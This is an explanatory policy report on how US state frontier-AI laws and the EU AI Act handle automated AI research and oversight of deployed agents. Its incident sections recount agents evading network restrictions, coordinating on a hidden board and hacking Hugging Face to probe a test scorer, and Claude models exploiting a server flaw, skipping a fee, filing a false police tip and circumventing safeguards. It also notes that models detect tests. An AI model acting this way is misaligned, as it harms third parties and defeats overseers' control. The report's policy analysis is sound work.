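# Mandatory independent review of self-improving AI and human oversight of deployed AI agents

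## Self-improving AI, AI agents and why lawmakers want outside checks

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human input. RSI in this strict sense has not happened yet, but AI systems already do part of the work of making AI, such as writing training code or running experiments. This is called automated AI research. It can be automated to different degrees, and RSI is the extreme case. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a system that could design and develop its own successor and says that "we are not there yet". Some people use the term RSI more loosely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied it to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and wrote that it "is starting to happen across the industry" (quoted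 in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

AI agents now do much of this work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. A company can run one model as thousands of agents at once, each with its own assignment. Developers also use new models internally, often months before the public can use them, and some models are never released. A rule that applies only from the day of public release does not cover this internal use.

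Lawmakers in the United States and Europe are responding by enacting and proposing two kinds of duty. One requires AI developers to undergo independent review by people who are not employed by the developer and do not answer to it. The other requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work, to keep competent people in charge of the agents that act for them.

Independent review can mean a compliance audit or a model evaluation. In a compliance audit, the reviewer checks whether a company did what the law or its own published safety plan requires. In a model evaluation, the reviewer tests what a model can do or tends to do. A developer can follow a weak plan to the letter and still have a model that can break into other people's computers, or ignore its plan and have a fairly harmless model. To interpret a claim that an AI company "passed an independent review," readers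 need to know which kind it was.

### How much AI research AI already does

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent in preview. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

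However, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the share of research it does. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, since lines of code measure only quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated about four times the output they would have managed without AI, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high. People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. How far away RSI is depends largely on whether AI will learn to do that well, which is still unknown.

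Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, including the 26% it leads, and runs no measured area with full autonomy.

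The term "leads" comes from a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI proposed in June 2026. The scale runs from 0, where people do not use AI for a task, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) defines level 3 ("collaborates") as AI doing large chunks of the task under close human direction while a person makes the decisions. At level 4 ("leads"), AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

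Someone still signs off on the 26%, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't require that person to understand what they are approving. Anthropic also graded its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records, on a scale whose designers describe their ratings as "quite subjective". The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be explained by generous grading alone, but lawmakers should be careful about using the 26% figure in a statute.

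### The Hugging Face incident

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. At the time, Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

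OpenAI had been running a model evaluation, a test of how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities. It meant the agents to work without access to the internet or to one another, but they got around both restrictions. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack, though no person had told them to attack anyone. Many had impossible tasks, and the investigators concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

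OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant, and the evaluations resumed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day. By then, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement, Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its systems.

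The main driver was a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use and never intended to release. This detail matters most for the design of laws, because a duty to test a model before release, or to publish a safety report alongside it, would never have applied to this one. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that requirements tied to public deployment do not address the risks of automated AI research. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fortune (2026) describes as OpenAI's most powerful publicly available model at the time, also took part, with its usual safeguards reduced. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their agents had also hacked companies during tests, after being given internet access by mistake.

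The investigation is an example of outside review that no law required. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could cover and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. It also shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the team back twice when they asked for more. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they wrote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting. Reviewers with a legal right of entry would have less reason for this worry because they would not depend on invitations.

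### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported on the first wave of signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by early August Willison (2026) put the count at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

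The signatories made one request, which was for the US government to back international work on methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. The frontier here means the most capable models of the day. As The Decoder (2026) stressed, the signatories asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause. They argued that every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow down together.

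The think tank IFP divided the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. It found empirical support for the first, with considerable uncertainty, and judged that the other two rest more on qualitative argument. It also called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. That criticism seems fair. Within weeks, people who agreed that a way to slow down would be useful disagreed about who should control it.

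On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. By contrast, in a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called the models' behaviour a "warning shot" and urged the laboratories to coordinate a slowdown.

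### What outsiders cannot see, and what supervisors cannot keep up with

AI development inside a company can advance beyond what outsiders know about it. The clearest evidence comes from a separate METR study, for which its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty. Human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant.

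Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that the company had not released. The difference is modest given the error bars, but it is in the expected direction, since people who can study only released models have older information. IFP had noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

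METR's access did not give the public the evidence either, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful to its conclusions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. The difficulty is real, and it means the public has to trust the reviewer's judgement, so it matters who chooses the reviewer and what the reviewer may see.

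Deployed agents can also do more than the people responsible for them can review. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. Over the month, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a person. People therefore see very little of what the agents do. These figures don't establish how well the filtering works, because nobody can count what it missed.

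Anthropic develops the models it monitors. A company that deploys agents bought from someone else has the same problem but knows less about the system. The National Law Review notes that most governance frameworks assume a human can observe, evaluate and intervene. It argues that a company can delegate work to an AI system but remains responsible for what the system does. It takes financial regulation as its example, which requires broker-dealers to name the individuals who supervise their automated systems.

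These problems need different remedies, because an auditor who visits a laboratory once a year cannot stop an agent partway through a bad transaction, and even an attentive employee supervising the agent at a bank cannot see what happens inside the company that trained the model.

### Where the main instruments stand

Some measures that people describe as AI safety rules are not binding. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The EU's AI Act applies in stages. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, and a July 2026 National Law Review article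 on the EU's Digital Omnibus gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Senate in September 2025. The International Bar Association reports that a British parliamentary committee has recommended a statutory AI oversight body. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment, but either company could reverse its decision.

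| Status in December 2026 | Instrument | Date and main point |
|---|---|---|
| Law in force | California SB 53 | Since January 2026: published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Law in force | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2026: the Commission can evaluate models and fine providers |
| Enacted, not yet applying | New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027: safety frameworks and incident reports |
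| Enacted, not yet applying | Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027; annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Enacted, not yet applying | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028: duties including human oversight |
| Bill | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate) | Introduced September 2025: federal evaluation of advanced AI |
| Recommendation | IFP's 23 policy measures | 2026: includes federal transparency rules for automated AI research |
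| Recommendation | UK Joint Committee on Human Rights | 2026: a single, independent AI oversight body |
| Voluntary promise | Evaluator access at Anthropic and OpenAI | September 2026: outsiders to receive access close to that of employees |

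## What frontier AI laws already require

California, New York and Illinois use the same template to regulate frontier AI. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer that breaks its plan, misleads the public about it or fails to report a serious accident, but no official approves a model before release. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting a regulator judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough.

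California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, then negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original article with text close to California's. The Illinois bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common state-level model.

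### Who is covered, and what they publish

Three statutes define frontier models and developers in almost identical words: California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who trains one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

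The New York law does not cover a company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The California and Illinois definitions have the same effect. A bank running a thousand Claude agents therefore has no obligations under these statutes, although Anthropic has substantial ones if its models pass the compute threshold.

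Large developers' main duty is to publish a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

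The statutes list the topics a framework must cover but let the company set its own standards. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which is a little more demanding. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable level of risk. Since a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little and word its promises loosely. Publication creates pressure for stronger, clearer promises, because rivals, journalists and legislators can compare the frameworks, but companies have no legal duty to make them.

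All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains only simple details, such as a contact mechanism, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

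"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

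| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
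| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

The later start of Illinois's framework requirement matters less because the same companies already have to publish a framework in California. Registration adds more in practice: from 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

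Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for counting as large, and a smaller share for the companies at the frontier, whose revenue is many times higher. The fines alone are unlikely to change an expensive decision, though a public finding that a company broke its own safety plan might.

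### What the clauses on internal use reach

The transparency report requirement doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company, because all three statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Giving a third party access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment.

Other clauses do cover internal use. The framework must address "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company must also explain how it reviews its safeguards before it decides to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". This makes the start of extensive internal use a decision point, as release is. However, no statute defines "extensively". Running 30,000 agents on a company's research would surely count, but a company that gives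 a new model to a single team for a month might reasonably think that this doesn't.

Large developers must then send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models, every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing, but in New York the regulator must agree to it. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. California and Illinois restrict them to officials with a specific need to know, while New York's office may pass them to other government bodies.

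The clause on summaries requires a developer to summarise "any" assessment it makes, but doesn't set how often it must make an assessment or what the assessment must examine. Those details are supposed to be in the framework, which the developer writes itself. These clauses also don't entitle the state to see the full assessment behind a summary. A regulator that receives two vague pages every quarter can compare them with the published framework and ask questions, but it has little other information to work with.

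None of the three laws mentions automated AI research. A developer does not have to report what share of its research AI carries out, how much computing power its agents use, whether its progress is speeding up, or whether its staff still understand the work they approve. It would have to address these matters only if it concluded that they raised one of the listed catastrophic risks. A careful company might well conclude that agents building their own successors could evade its control, but a less careful one could treat the same activity as a productivity gain and leave it out. The state would have no obvious way to detect this from the summary.

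Some of this could change without a new statute. New York's office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count recursive self-improvement among the challenges California still has to respond to.

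### Whistleblowers

A company's employees are the people most likely to know if its summaries leave something out. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Illinois also allows reports to its emergency management agency.

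Large developers in both states must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The employee who raised the concern receives monthly updates, and officers and directors receive the reports every quarter, except for anyone the employee accuses. In California courts, once an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

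The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a training team who notices agents trading messages on a forbidden board may have no such responsibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Illinois offers broader protection, since its general Whistleblower Act also covers any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a government agency. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law.

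### How incident reporting works

A developer that discovers something alarming first has to decide whether it is a "critical safety incident". The statutes list four possibilities:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury;
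- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

Only the item on deception covers near misses. The others apply only if someone has been hurt or a catastrophic-scale event has caused harm.

If the event qualifies, the developer notifies the state body shown in the table, and in Illinois the attorney general as well. In California, it has 15 days from discovering the incident to do so. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from when it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't put off the deadline by investigating until it is certain. The first report can give just the date, why the event qualifies and a plain description, and the developer can amend it later.

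In California, New York and Illinois, developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report goes to an appropriate authority for the emergency, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and people outside government will see only anonymised, aggregated summaries, which are due from California in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. None of the statutes requires a developer to notify the people or organisations its model has harmed.

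### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases, mostly from evaluations, in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways the company did not intend. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a security flaw in a script on the university's server, and used it to run commands on the server and finish its calculations. In another test, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* adds that this happened several times in the same evaluation.

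In one case from ordinary internal use, Claude Mythos 5 was working for a company researcher when it found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token. It used one to query a database without paying the fee.

The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page described no suspect. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police site marked the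 tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the company also briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies and notified each agency. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

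The tip almost certainly did not start a statutory reporting deadline. California's law was the only one of the three in force, and its reporting duty applies only to frontier models. Haiku 4.5 may be too small to pass the compute threshold. Even if it does, the tip injured nobody, came nowhere near catastrophic damage and involved no theft of weights. The remaining ground for reporting is a model deceiving its developer. If Claude deceived anyone, it was the police, and Anthropic interprets the transcript as the model producing example content, not trying to mislead.

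Another of the October findings comes closer. Several Claude models used free link-shortening services to get around length limits that Anthropic places on some of its web tools as a safeguard. This circumvented one of the developer's controls, but someone would still have to show that the technique was deceptive and that it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a shortened link is weak evidence of either.

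If the false tip had qualified for reporting, Anthropic's nine days from discovery to notification would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one. But the tip had gone unnoticed for 72 days, and no deadline in these laws limits how long a developer may take to find out what its models have done. The report would also have gone to California's emergency office, not to the police in Philadelphia, which is outside all three states.

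Detection has been slow in other cases too. In September Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a third party's machine in January, during a hacking exercise that wrongly had internet access. The model gained administrator rights and viewed one person's personal information, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. A duty to monitor models during testing might have shortened the eight-month delay, but cutting California's reporting deadline from 15 days to three would not have.

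### The gap the summer exposed

SB 53 also did not cover the hacking cases, which were far more serious than the false tip. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but not those that cause less than $1 billion in damage and hurt nobody. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, considers the omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

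In August, OpenAI also called for California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The amendment would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and it would address detection, which the existing deadlines do not. It would not cover the false tip, because anyone can fill in a public form, and it probably would not cover the unpaid database query. Lawmakers may accept that, since an incident system that collects every misdirected form could make important reports harder to find. However, a regulator could also learn a lot from a few thousand small cases about how often agents ignore their limits.

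On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, had already brought its own case, which OpenAI called "completely without merit". Lawsuits can address conduct that a reporting statute misses, but they come after the damage and can take years.

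### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test. Providers that place such a model on the EU market must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists these risks, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offences, harmful manipulation and AI acting outside human control.

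These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales, which for any large developer is many times what an American state could collect for a single violation.

The Act describes adequate risk management only briefly, and a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary and the Act's duties apply either way, but following the Code is the simplest way to show compliance. Signatories write a safety and security framework, much as in California, and send the AI Office a report on each covered model. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay", depending on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to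 health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The attack on Hugging Face fits this scheme much better than it fits SB 53, because a serious breach counts here even if nobody dies and losses stay below a billion dollars. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them on their hacking incidents before disclosing them publicly. OpenAI announced its role a day after its staff made the connection, so it seems to have briefed the Commission well within the five-day limit.

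### Does the research exemption cover internal testing?

Whether the Act applied to these events is disputed. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before the model reaches the market, so some lawyers argue that it does not cover a model still being tested, whatever the model does. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

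The plain wording supports the lawyers. The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but its drafters had planned field trials in mind, and it is far from clear that an accidental escape counts as such testing. The official's reading is also awkward because, if the Act starts to apply only when a model gets out, the provider had no duty under it to assess the risk of an escape beforehand, when an assessment could have helped.

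The Commission may have another argument, at least against OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was already publicly available, so an exclusion for models that have not reached the market is a poor defence for it. The Commission could make the risk-assessment argument about that model without claiming that the law begins to apply when a model escapes. The argument is harder to make for the unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack.

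The inquiry had not reached a formal stage by early December 2026. In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information about safety, external evaluation and monitoring of model use, which some news reports described as the opening of an investigation. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

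## How a law could define and measure self-improvement

A law that requires outside review of automated AI research must first define that research, which none of the three state laws does. It also needs a trigger, meaning a measurable fact that makes a company or a model subject to the requirement. A rough definition may be enough if the only consequence is a report to a regulator, but companies will dispute the wording if the consequence is an order to stop work.

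The main candidates for a trigger are training compute, company revenue, a model's tested ability to do AI research, the share of research that no person reviews, and the share of compute that goes to research run by AI. The statutes already use compute and revenue because officials can check them fairly easily, but neither measures self-improvement. The other three come closer to measuring it, but developers hold most of the data.

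### Training compute

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The developer knows this number from its own records, but outsiders have to estimate it because most laboratories keep it secret.

The laws count training compute differently. California, New York and Illinois include compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The EU's AI Act counts cumulative training compute, and its recitals include other work meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic data. If a developer has an older model write a large body of training text for a new one, that compute counts towards the EU total, but the developer could argue that it doesn't count under the state laws. The European Commission can also designate a model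 as carrying systemic risk even if its training compute is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the states' threshold. Many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The states also count reinforcement learning, but this doesn't change the comparison, because Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes training after the first stage, according to LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply in the same thread points out that "most" still allows the company's largest models to exceed the threshold.

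These laws don't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report or report serious incidents for a Claude model below the threshold. If any of its models is above the threshold, Anthropic must publish a framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. The safety reports Anthropic publishes on models below the threshold are voluntary.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish drew a similar conclusion. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that since June the company has recommended a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. McCandlish also said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold. This can only be part of the explanation, because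 the attack also didn't meet SB 53's tests for injury and damage.

A lower threshold would help for a while. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start of 2026 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after that. Cutting the threshold tenfold would offset only about 15 months of progress. A legislature that writes a number into a statute would have to keep lowering it or let a regulator do so.

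A per-model threshold also leaves out experiments, the part of the work where agents could most quickly speed up the next generation of models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies use large amounts of compute to test training recipes before they commit to a long run. If agents ran 1,000 experiments of 10^23 operations each, they would use 10^26 operations in total, but no single model would come near the threshold.

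### Revenue and other measures of size

Revenue is easier to verify than compute because accountants already audit it and listed companies publish it. A company also can't avoid the $500 million test in the state laws by splitting into smaller ones, since the laws count affiliates' revenue.

A revenue threshold misses a laboratory that sells little. A company could raise several billion dollars, spend it all on agents that do AI research, and have none of a large developer's duties until the year after its sales pass $500 million. If the company keeps its best models internal, its sales may never reflect how capable they are. The California Legislature (2025) accepted in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require more legislation.

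A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several other measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million in annual spending on AI research and development, and more than 500 employees in AI work. The spending measure suits a rule on self-improvement best, because a company that automates its research still has to pay for the compute. Headcount suits it worst because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, automation could let a small number of researchers do much of the work. A company might therefore drop below 500 employees as AI agents took over more of the research.

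A regulator can use size tests to decide which companies must answer questions about their research, but not to identify which of them are close to handing that research over to AI.

### Tested ability to do AI research

A law could instead apply once a model passes a test of AI research skill. In existing tests, models compete in machine-learning contests, reproduce published papers from scratch, or work on research engineering problems that human experts have also tried. Outsiders can run such tests on public models, but they need the developer's cooperation for unreleased ones. Anthropic, for example, gave METR benchmark scores for its unreleased models, according to ETV Bharat.

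Some companies already use ability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's threshold, which refers to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if its impact, compared with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Neither threshold is a test score, so someone has to judge whether a model has reached it, and at present the company does this itself.

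A statute could specify a benchmark score, but scores go out of date quickly as models reach the top of a test, and benchmarks measure tidy tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than popular forecasts predicted. Anthropic also accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

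If passing a test brings legal duties, a developer has a reason to want a low score. Scores depend heavily on the tools and instructions given to the model, so a weak set-up could keep a capable model below the threshold without anyone falsifying a result. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A regulator that relied on scores would need its own evaluators to try to get the best performance out of the model.

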